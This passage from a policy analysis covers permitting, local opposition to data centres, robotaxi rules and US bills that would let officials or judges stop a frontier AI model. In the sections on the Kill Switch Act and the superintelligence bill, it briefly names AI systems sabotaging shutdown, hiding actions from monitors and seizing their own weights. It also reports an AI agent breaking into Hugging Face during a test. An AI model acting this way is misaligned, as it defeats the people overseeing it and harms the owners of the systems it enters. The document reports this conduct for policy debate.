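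The Act also lets FERC approve some interstate power lines when a state will not. FERC no longer has to wait for the Energy Department to designate a corridor, the step at which the department's plans failed in 2011.

In *Congress Should Press Pause on BAAJA*, Vladeck praised the bill's provisions on power lines but opposed its limits on courts. Vladeck, a trustee of the environmental law group Earthjustice, argued that *Seven County* had already made NEPA a weaker tool for blocking projects. He also objected that the bill had reached the Senate floor without a hearing or a committee report. Many environmental groups and Native American tribes also opposed the bill, while labour unions and the clean energy and fossil fuel industries supported it, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*.

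### Offshore wind and the permits that did not hold

Developers can clear every veto point and still lose a project if the government withdraws its permission. In August 2025 BOEM ordered work to stop on Revolution Wind, a wind farm under construction off New England, citing unspecified national security concerns. A federal court blocked the order in September. On 22 December BOEM suspended Revolution Wind again, along with four other East Coast projects, for 90 days. Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast* (2026) puts the five projects' combined capacity at roughly 5.8 gigawatts.

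The developers sued, and from January 2026 judges granted preliminary injunctions that let construction resume. Law360's *Feds' Wind Farm National Security Claim Faces Skepticism* reports that some of the judges suggested the government was not making its security argument in good faith. To keep building, the developers needed the same remedy that opponents of wind farms seek to stop construction. They still lost weeks of work without compensation, and the rulings did not protect them from another order halting construction.

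The government has since tried to reopen the permits themselves. In August 2026 a court allowed BOEM to reconsider its approval of Atlantic Shores, a wind project planned off New Jersey (Zhang, 2026, *Trump admin to reconsider permits for Atlantic Shores wind project*). That autumn the government asked courts to send back its approvals of Revolution Wind and two other projects.

These disputes affected the permitting bills. A late change to the SPEED Act allowed the administration to keep blocking some offshore wind farms, and the main association of wind developers withdrew its support, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Passes Bill Speeding Permitting Review for Energy and Infrastructure* (2025). The 2026 Act instead generally forbids agencies to revoke or suspend a fully approved project's permits if those permits were in effect on or after 6 November 2026. The rule protects pipelines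 as well as wind farms, so some Democrats objected that it would stop a future president from cancelling fossil fuel projects.

The protection has wide exceptions. An agency can still act under a court order, which might include an order sending an approval back to the agency at the government's own request. It can also act "pursuant to any applicable law or regulation", and critics quoted by Cox, Castle & Nicholson fear that a hostile administration could use this wording to justify almost anything.

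A developer can separately sue an agency for deliberately delaying or refusing one type of project, and could win 50 to 100 per cent of the expected construction cost. It must first prove that delays or refusals for that type have risen substantially compared with the previous ten years. The Act does not define "substantially", and agencies do not consistently keep these figures by project type.

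## How far do local objections, legislatures and lawsuits hold back data centres and driverless cars?

The permitting law of 2026 mainly affects federal agencies, but local authorities make most of the decisions about data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models. Even a supportive White House therefore has little control over local delays, as Data Center Watch points out in *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. Driverless cars also need permission, usually from a state, to carry passengers with nobody at the wheel.

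### The votes of 3 November 2026

Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres on 3 November 2026, and the side that wanted to limit development won 40 of them. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers (Giella, *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*, 2026). The one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota (The New Republic, *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot*, 2026).

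Many of the 40 measures set a limit on electricity use, typically 25 megawatts, rather than banning data centres outright, and others applied only for a short period, such as 180 days, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). One in Kansas banned, for ten years, data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. The question in Monroeville, Ohio, was non-binding (Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026)).

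The towns were also not a random sample, because most states require a petition or some other sign of public support before a measure can go on the ballot, so votes tend to happen where opponents are already organised. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures, according to CNA's *AI data center boom faces backlash at US ballot box* (2026). But opposition extends well beyond these towns. In an August poll by the research service Heatmap Pro, 75 per cent of Americans said they would oppose a data centre near their home. Opponents commonly worry about electricity bills, water, noise and property values.

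### Can voters stop a project that already has its permits?

Trenton, Ohio, changed its zoning rules in 2025 to allow data centres in an industrial district. The developer Prologis planned a 250-megawatt data centre there, and the city issued the project's zoning certificate on 16 December. A resident challenged the site plan in April 2026 and lost in June. By then other residents were collecting signatures for a ballot measure, and Prologis had spent more than $31 million, according to WCPO (2026).

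In November about 80 per cent of voters in Trenton backed a change to the city charter that prohibits data centres using more than 25 megawatts, a tenth of what Prologis had planned. On 9 November lawyers for the residents demanded that the city revoke the zoning certificate. Three days later Prologis, which put its total spending at $42.3 million, sued the city in federal court. WVXU's *Developer sues Trenton over voter-approved data center ban* reports that the company wants the court to declare the ban unconstitutional and stop it from blocking the project. Construction continued while the case was pending.

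The case depends on vested rights, the legal protection a developer can gain by relying on a valid permit. An Ohio zoning lawyer told WCPO that state law clearly prevents a new charter amendment from applying to an existing project like this one. The residents' lawyers argue that the charter overrides the city's zoning decisions. In 1870, Lewis Dillwyn made much the same argument as Prologis when he said Parliament should not impose new conditions on railways it had already approved.

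If Prologis wins, other developers will have a reason to start building before opponents can organise a vote, and opponents will have a reason to act earlier. Some already do. In some places, rumours of a data centre alone have set off organised resistance, according to a report quoted in *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026).

Earlier rules also protected a project in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania. The city tightened its zoning in October 2026, but in November its planning commission voted 5–0 to approve a data centre because the developers had applied before the change. The developers said they would still try to meet as many of the new requirements as possible.

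### Two counties, two kinds of lawsuit

Officials in Hill County, Texas, tried to stop data centre construction before developers had their approvals, voting 3–2 in early May 2026 for a one-year moratorium on new data centres outside the county's towns. A company with rights to buy 800 acres sued later that month. According to K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Texas County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026), the company argued that Texas counties have only the powers the state gives them, which do not include halting development. It also demanded compensation, claiming that the moratorium had made its purchase rights worthless.

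The county repealed the moratorium about a week after the company sued, and the case was then dismissed (Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*). No judge had ruled on the county's powers. The county now instead requires developers to submit detailed information about roads, infrastructure and the resources a project would use. K&L Gates, a law firm, warns developers and investors that such a review can delay a project or raise its cost without formally blocking it.

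Other moratoriums may be harder to overturn. Some states expressly allow local governments to impose them, and courts often accept a pause of up to a year if officials use the time to write new rules, according to Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026). A permanent ban is more vulnerable because a town usually cannot exclude a lawful use of land altogether. When developers sued Gibraltar, Michigan, over its moratorium, a legal expert suggested they might be trying to get the city to negotiate (Allnutt, 2026, *Gibraltar faces data center developer lawsuit after city passes moratorium*).

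Opponents of a data centre in Stokes County, North Carolina, have used lawsuits to challenge it. County commissioners approved the rezoning of 1,800 acres for the project in January 2026, then reversed the decision in April after the Southern Environmental Law Center alleged procedural errors. The developer applied again and won approval in September. WHQR's *Stokes County faces new lawsuit over massive data center project* reports that environmental advocates have now sued over that decision too. They say the commissioners relied on incomplete and inaccurate summaries, some written by AI, to support a decision they had already made.

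The first challenge delayed the developer by about eight months. In the second, the challengers are asking a judge to overturn the approval, arguing that the commissioners did not study the evidence properly. Plaintiffs in NEPA lawsuits make a similar argument against federal permits.

### Where the $130 billion estimate comes from

News reports often say that opponents cancelled or delayed $130 billion of data centres in early 2026. The figure comes from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), which counted at least 75 projects "blocked or delayed" between January and March. Data Center Watch, run by the AI research firm 10a Labs, finds projects through local news, government filings, petitions and social media. The headline of The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects* (2026) left out the delays.

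Data Center Watch's 2025 report counted a project as blocked if local authorities refused it or the developer withdrew it in response to opposition. It counted a project as delayed if its schedule had slipped but the developer was still seeking approval. Of the $64 billion in that report, $18 billion was blocked and $46 billion delayed. The public summary for early 2026 does not separate the two categories, but if the proportions were the same, only about $37 billion of the $130 billion would have been blocked.

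A project counted as blocked may have only moved to a nearby site. One $14 billion proposal in Arizona made up more than three-quarters of the total value of blocked projects in the 2025 report. Its developer, Tract, withdrew it in May 2024 and announced a similar project nearby three months later, this time with the local mayor's support. The tracker treats a proposal on a new site as a separate project, so the original still counts as blocked.

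The report's total for delayed projects includes each project's full value, however short the delay. It includes all $3 billion for a project in Powhatan County, Virginia, that officials deferred in July 2024 and approved that October. According to the report, power supplies, regulations and market conditions can also contribute to a delay, so opponents may not be responsible for all of it.

Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* counts only projects whose value is public, which pushes its total down. But developers can inflate the total by announcing huge projects without having the money or customers to build them. An analyst at the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, quoted by the American Public Power Association, says much of the planned capacity belongs to new developers with a few massive, speculative projects.

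Heatmap Pro's separate estimate covers only cancellations after sustained local opposition, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). It includes another $130 billion, for a different part of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's figure for the second quarter.

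| Tracker | Period | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | $68 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | January–September 2026 | Cancelled | $260 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | July–September 2026 | Cancelled | $130 billion |

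Heatmap Pro's figures imply about $130 billion of cancellations in the first half of 2026. Data Center Watch's figures for the two quarters add up to $198 billion, although a project delayed in both might be counted twice. The two totals could be consistent, since only Data Center Watch's includes delays. For the third quarter, however, *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts halted investment at $64 billion, about half of Heatmap Pro's figure. The trackers all show that opposition has grown since 2024, but their totals are too uncertain to show exactly how fast.

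### Fewer data centres, or data centres somewhere else?

Computing power matters more to AI companies than the announced value of their buildings. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports that Heatmap Pro counted 25 projects cancelled in 2025 after local opposition. Together they would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts. Hiar (2026), in *Data center construction delays grow*, reports that developers planned to complete 140 projects in 2026 with a total demand of 16 gigawatts. The cancelled projects would have opened over several years, so their cancellation did not reduce the 2026 total by 4.7 gigawatts.

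Data Center Watch recorded $198 billion of projects blocked or delayed between December 2025 and June 2026. American data centre capacity under construction still rose by 48 per cent in those six months, according to the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, quoted by CNA. But most buildings under construction in June would have received their permits earlier, so the effect of recent refusals may not appear for another year or two.

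The $68 billion of projects blocked in the second quarter is about 9 per cent of the $745 billion that the largest technology companies were expected to invest in 2026, but this ratio does not show what share of the year's construction opponents stopped. The $68 billion would have been spent over several years, partly by other developers, and the $745 billion is not limited to the United States.

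Unlike a railway, a planned data centre can usually move to another town. Baron Fung, an analyst at the research firm Dell'Oro, told CNA that developers facing restrictions in Ohio would probably build elsewhere. If a company moves a one-gigawatt project to another county and opens it a year late, a tracker may count the whole gigawatt as blocked, although the company has lost only a year's use of it.

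Opponents can also get a project changed without forcing it to another site. DC Blox withdrew a proposal in Henrico County, Virginia, in 2024 after residents and county staff raised concerns about noise and appearance. It later proposed a building a third of the size, on the same site but farther from homes. Fortune (2026) reported that residents in Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, but construction began weeks later.

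Moving a project is harder when a whole state stops issuing permits. New York's legislature passed a one-year pause on permits for large data centres in 2026, and Governor Greg Abbott imposed a moratorium on approvals in Texas. Heatmap Pro says its cancellation figures leave out some projects that these two moratoriums have stalled. Maine's legislature voted in April to halt permits for data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill. She said she would have signed it if it had exempted a project in the town of Jay that had strong local support.

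Developers who move to a new site can still wait years for a connection to the electricity grid. The data centre may also need a new power line, which opponents can fight separately. After Fairfax County, Virginia, gave one project initial approval in 2024, its opponents turned to fighting the substation and transmission lines it needed.

Power shortages were delaying data centres before the November votes. The energy research firm Sightline Climate expected 30 to 50 per cent of the projects due in 2026 to open late, and blamed power constraints and equipment shortages as well as opposition. In February it knew of only nine cancelled projects, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). If a project cannot get electricity until 2029, a six-month zoning dispute in 2026 may not delay its opening.

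The supply of chips also limits computing power. If manufacturers can supply enough chips for only ten data centres, a town that blocks an eleventh does not reduce total computing power. Local opposition slows AI development only if land and permits are scarcer than electricity and chips, or if moving a project delays its power supply. The evidence so far suggests that opponents have caused many projects to move and delayed some of them, but it does not show that they have slowed the most advanced AI. A town also cannot use these local powers to stop a company from releasing a model it has trained elsewhere.

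The largest companies can probably cope best, because they can afford to pursue several sites at once. Those that already own approved sites may even benefit. National Law Review suggests that restrictions on new data centres make existing ones more valuable and could allow their owners to charge higher rents.

### Driverless cars in Texas, California and New York

After a refusal, a data centre developer can move elsewhere more easily than a robotaxi company can, because a robotaxi company needs permission in the city where its customers live. American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and states decide whether a car may operate without a driver.

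In 2017 the Texas legislature allowed driverless cars that could obey traffic laws and barred cities from regulating them. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened its robotaxi service to the public in Austin in March 2025. That autumn the local school district found that Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. It asked Waymo to suspend service while children were getting on and off, but the company refused, and the district could not force it to stop. Waymo recalled the software in December. A state law passed in 2025 requires companies to obtain an authorisation that state officials can suspend.

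Driverless taxis in California need approval from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether the cars can operate, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they can carry paying passengers. In August 2023 the commission voted 3–1 to let Waymo and Cruise charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, although city officials objected that the cars had obstructed emergency crews.

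In October 2023 a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise driverless car, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxi service in December 2024.

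Waymo kept its permits. In early 2024 local authorities objected to its plan to expand into Los Angeles and the area south of San Francisco. The commission suspended the application for up to 120 days but approved it on 1 March, well before that period ended. California thus stopped one company after a serious failure while letting another grow.

New York has been much more restrictive. State law generally requires a driver to keep a hand on the wheel. In August 2025 New York City gave Waymo permission to test up to eight cars with a trained person in the driver's seat. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in January 2026 to allow limited robotaxi services outside the city, but withdrew the plan the next month because it lacked support in the legislature. In Boston, city councillors considered an ordinance in 2025 that would require a human safety operator in every driverless car.

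The available safety data favour Waymo. A study compared 56.7 million miles of its driverless travel up to January 2025 with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. It found 85 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians. Waymo produced the study itself, and the figure for serious injuries rests on very few crashes. The distance was also too short to compare deaths, because human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one over 56.7 million miles at the American average of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles.

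If Waymo's good safety results hold up, keeping its cars off the road means more people are injured. How many more depends on how people would otherwise travel. A robotaxi may prevent a crash when it replaces a journey in a human-driven car, but it adds another car to the road when it replaces a subway journey. Waymo's results also do not show that every company's cars are safe, as Cruise's failure made clear.

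## Who can stop the release of a frontier AI model, now and under the bills before Congress?

No American law requires a company to get a permit before it releases a frontier AI model, so a company can release one unless someone stops it. Waymo, by contrast, needed approval from two state agencies before it could charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. In the summer of 2026, the federal government nevertheless interrupted or limited the release of models from two companies, using export controls against one and making a request to the other. Members of Congress have proposed several ways to give officials or judges explicit power to stop a model.

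### Washington's summer of 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI models. It lets the government assess the national security risks of the most advanced ones before public release, according to Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident, US lawmakers want the power*. The reviews are voluntary, and the order explicitly does not create a licensing requirement.

Ten days later the government imposed export controls that took two Anthropic models offline until 1 July. Export controls restrict the supply of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, and American rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. A company with customers worldwide may find it hard to exclude every foreigner quickly, so export controls can interrupt service for Americans too.

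A company has little chance of overturning an export control in court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the law that lets judges strike down arbitrary agency decisions, the same law that opponents of pipelines and railways rely on in NEPA cases. The company can still argue that the government has violated the Constitution.

The government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 but did not impose a legal control. OpenAI offered the model as a limited preview until officials cleared a wider release. A voluntary agreement leaves no order for a judge to strike down, and a company that wants officials to clear its model has good reason not to sue them.

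In August the administration followed the order with an unpublished framework, so outsiders cannot check what evidence leads officials to request a delay or how long a review may take.

The government reviews models early for national security reasons. When a model can help attackers break into a bank or a power station, officials have a better chance of preventing harm if they find out before attackers can use it. Critics call the arrangement de facto licensing, because companies may wait for official approval even though no law requires it. The export controls make this charge more plausible, because a developer that has seen Anthropic lose two products for 19 days may hesitate to refuse a government request.

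On the other hand, the order creates no licence, and OpenAI agreed to its preview. Neither episode shows what happens to a company that refuses a request, because OpenAI complied and Anthropic faced a legal control rather than a request. But if companies feel obliged to comply, they have fewer protections than under a formal licensing system. A utility applying for a nuclear licence knew which documents to submit and could argue its case at a public hearing.

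### Powers in Europe and China

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold, or of learning that it will. The threshold depends on training, so the notice can arrive well before the launch, but the developer does not have to wait for an answer before releasing the model.

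The European Commission can demand documents and test the model. It can then request that the developer reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model in Europe. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The company can challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

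China's system is closer to a permit. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the government. In practice, regulators test large models before accepting the filing, and the company waits for the result. They examine political content as well as security because the rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

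The Cyberspace Administration of China had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024. It publishes which services it accepts but not which it refuses, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the procedure stops a model. The rules cover only models offered to the public in China, so a developer could use a model internally, or release it only abroad, without going through the procedure.

### State laws and private lawsuits

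California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. The state attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives nobody the power to hold up a release.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature later agreed on amendments that removed the ban.

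Illinois's SB 315 appears to be a similar law. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, which explains a federal bill on frontier models, calls the three state laws closely related. The bill would displace their rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports.

There is no permit for private plaintiffs to challenge, so they have to seek an injunction under some other law. In federal court they also need standing, and the Supreme Court held in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) that a feared injury must generally be "certainly impending" to establish it. Someone who fears that an unreleased model could help a terrorist would struggle to meet that standard.

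Courts are more likely to hear a suit from people who say a model has already injured them. In 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and asked the court to order the destruction of models that incorporated its articles. But a copyright suit depends on whether the developer copied someone's work, so it cannot stop a dangerous model trained on lawfully obtained text.

Federal consumer protection law can also apply to a model after its release. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission accused Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, of deceiving its users about facial recognition. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

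Two bills in Congress, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would make it easier to sue after an AI agent hacks someone. They would let people hold operators and developers liable for the hacking, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The prospect of paying damages might persuade a company to postpone a release, but the company would still make the decision.

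### How the FRONTIER Act would stop a model

Trahan's summary describes the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A single chip doing a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform that many.

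The Secretary could act when a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys or damages more than $1 billion of property. The model must also do one of the following:

- provide help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that people could not get from public sources
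- carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

An imminent catastrophic risk is then "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Under this wording, a risk can be imminent even if the disaster is not. If a model can already give dangerous help with a virus, the risk is arguably present even if an attack would take years to prepare. The Secretary's power could extend further than the word "imminent" suggests, though a court might read the definition more narrowly.

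The power also covers development and internal use, so the Secretary could halt a training run or stop a company from using a model in its own research before a public launch. The Secretary could also impose a narrower restriction, such as closing one channel of access or requiring a particular safeguard.

The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary would notify the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary decided that the danger left no time. The developer would have ten days from receiving the order to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The order would lapse after 45 days, or a week after the decision if that came sooner. The Secretary could not issue another provisional order on the same facts.

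To suspend a model for longer, the Secretary would have to issue a final order while the provisional order is still in effect. The final order would require a written finding with supporting facts and would last 90 days, so the two orders together could stop a model for up to 135 days. The Secretary could renew the final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but would have to make a new finding each time. The Secretary would have to lift an order once the risk had passed or the developer had met the order's conditions.

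These periods are short compared with the years a wind farm or reactor can wait for permission, but a new model may soon face better competitors. If a developer expects to lead its rivals for six months, a 45-day order takes up a quarter of that time and 135 days three-quarters.

### Who has to prove what, and to whom

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the provisional order and give the developer the information behind that order. But the Secretary would also decide the outcome and could choose the officer who conducts the hearing.

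No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, unless the developer claimed that the law was unconstitutional. The developer could then sue only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. To have the final order set aside, it would have to show that the order was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Judges apply much the same test to agencies' environmental reviews, and the agencies usually win. The court would have to set a timetable within ten days, but the order would stay in force unless the judge suspended it.

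A developer that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day for each violation. The government could also get an injunction without the usual proof of irreparable harm. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill would also bar federal officials, including the President, from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. A developer could sue over any other attempt. The clause might not have prevented the export controls of June, because officials could argue that it did not apply to controls justified by the danger of foreign access rather than by an imminent catastrophe.

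The largest developers would also have to hire an outside organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess how well they manage catastrophic risks. This rule would cover companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. If the assessor decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours, but it could not stop a release itself.

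### A shutdown order after an incident

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on the same day, would give a similar power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and the Secretary could order developers to use it after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

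The company, rather than the government, would carry out the order, and officials would check that it had complied, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The order would have to be proportionate, so the Secretary might start by making the company limit access, reduce the system's computing power or disable one capability.

Under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security could act only after a "covered incident", such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from the people monitoring it or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage would also count. These thresholds are much lower than those in the FRONTIER Act, but the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act on a predicted disaster.

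The Kill Switch Act would probably do little to stop a new model's first release. It would cover a system only if the computing power used to develop it cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices and the company had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A new model has earned nothing, so the Act would not cover it unless regulators treated it as a new version of an existing product.

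The bill might not even cover the incident that prompted it. Two days before Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, introduced it, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This happened during an internal test of the agent's hacking ability, and one of the models involved was unreleased. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only systems offered to outside users and excludes incidents during structured testing.

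The FRONTIER Act does cover internal use, but to suspend a model after a similar breach, the Secretary would have to find a material risk of an incident causing more than 50 serious casualties or $1 billion in damage.

### Giving the decision to a judge

Anthropic has drafted a proposal under which only a judge could suspend a model, at the request of the Commerce Department. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Secretary could suspend the model first and defend the decision later. A court hearing need not take long, since federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours in an emergency.

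Senators have discussed a third arrangement, set out in a draft by John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a senior Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on the draft. Developers would have a legal duty to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court.

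The senators had not settled how much power the government would have, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. If officials had to test a model before its release, a slow test could delay the release even if they never issued an order. If the developer ran the tests, officials would depend on its results when deciding whether to block the release.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Senate draft | Anthropic's draft |
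|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | Loss of control or serious unintended harm | Government judges a model unsafe | Request from the Commerce Department |
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | The government | A judge |
| Burden of proof and time limits | Secretary must justify the order at a hearing; 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | Order must be proportionate to the incident | Extent of the power still under discussion in September | Department must persuade the judge first |
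| How a company can object | Agency hearing, then one federal court in Washington | Company can contest the order | Federal court | Before the judge |
| Status in December 2026 | In a House committee; one sponsor rewriting it | In a House committee | No text published by mid-September | Company proposal |

### Bills that would reverse the default

All four proposals would let a company release a model unless someone intervened. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would instead pause the development of advanced AI until Congress set up a federal agency to protect the public from its risks. It would also ban the release of superintelligence.

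According to Crowell & Moring, the abilities by which the bill defines superintelligence include speeding up AI research, entering secured systems without authorisation and continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down. OpenAI's agent arguably showed the second ability when it broke into Hugging Face. The number of existing models the ban would cover therefore depends on whether a model must have all of the listed abilities or only some.

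Representative Ro Khanna, who co-sponsored that bill, plans one of his own. Until federal safeguards were in place, it would prohibit models that can repeatedly improve themselves, and employees who deployed an unauthorised system could face criminal penalties.

### The bills in December 2026

States were still acting without a comprehensive federal AI law when Keith (2026) reported on the debate on 2 December in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Obernolte had hoped the House Energy and Commerce Committee would hold a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in September that Obernolte thought the House could vote in December on a package that included the act.

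The bill had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, but its two authors no longer fully agreed. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not yet accepted her changes.

One of those changes concerns the original bill's preemption clause, which would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers over the transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risks. The clause expressly covers any rule that requires approval before a model's release, if the rule is meant to reduce those risks, so no state could set up its own licensing system for dangerous models.

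On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let states keep laws that protect the public more than the federal one does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month. If the text allows states to require approval before release, one large state could affect the whole country, because a developer would have to wait for its approval or launch elsewhere first and block users there. A data centre company can build in another county if one opposes it, but few AI companies would want to give up all their customers in California or New York.

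The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January 2027, after which its supporters would have to reintroduce it. House Democrats had elected him caucus chair on 18 November, so he will have more influence over the next Congress's agenda.

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, which will put Thune and Cruz in the minority from January. Trump can still veto any bill that lacks two-thirds support in each chamber.

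## What is the case for building veto points into frontier AI deployment?

Supporters of the bills before Congress agree that someone should be able to stop a frontier model before it causes serious harm, though they disagree about who. Fines and lawsuits usually come after the harm. They may deter a careless company, but they cannot undo a pandemic, and nobody can recall a model once strangers have copied its weights.

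### What waiting can buy

Suppose a model would bring a benefit *B* in each of two periods. There is a chance *p* that it is dangerous, in which case releasing it causes an irreversible loss *L*. A regulator can hold the model back for one period to review it, and the review has a chance *d* of detecting the danger if there is one.

If the company releases the model immediately, the expected value is 2*B* − *pL*. If the regulator reviews it first, the public loses the first period's benefit, and the model comes out in the second period unless the review finds a danger. The expected value is then

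(1 − *pd*)*B* − *p*(1 − *d*)*L*.

Waiting is better when

*pdL* > *B*(1 + *pd*).

The left side is the loss that the review prevents on average. The right side is the benefit the public gives up, which is one period's benefit for certain and the second period's if the regulator blocks the model. With *B* at 10, *p* at 5 per cent and *d* at 80 per cent, the results are:

| Loss if the model is dangerous | Value of immediate release | Value of reviewing first |
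|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 8.6 |
| 260 | 7 | 7 |
| 500 | −5 | 4.6 |

If the loss is 500, releasing the model immediately is worse than never releasing it, which has a value of zero. A review makes the model worth releasing, so a power to refuse can sometimes help a useful product reach the public.

But with a loss of 500, the review needs at least a 41 per cent chance of detecting the danger to justify the wait. A review that detects nothing leaves the public 10 worse off. False alarms also reduce the value of reviewing first, by about 1 if the regulator wrongly blocks one safe model in ten.

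A company may not wait voluntarily, because it would bear only part of the loss. If it keeps the whole benefit but expects to bear only a tenth of a loss of 500, immediate release is worth 17.5 to it and waiting only 9.1. Competition also discourages waiting. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which longer safety research makes a catastrophe less likely but gives rivals time to launch first. A veto removes that disadvantage among the companies it covers.

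*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models the same choice for a whole economy. In the model, a new technology such as generative AI can raise growth in every sector, but it may turn out to have very harmful uses, and sectors that have already adopted it may then be unable to abandon it. As time passes without a disaster, society grows more confident that none is coming. If the chance of a coming disaster starts at 50 per cent, and the disaster would take two years to arrive on average, then after two years without one the chance falls to about 27 per cent.

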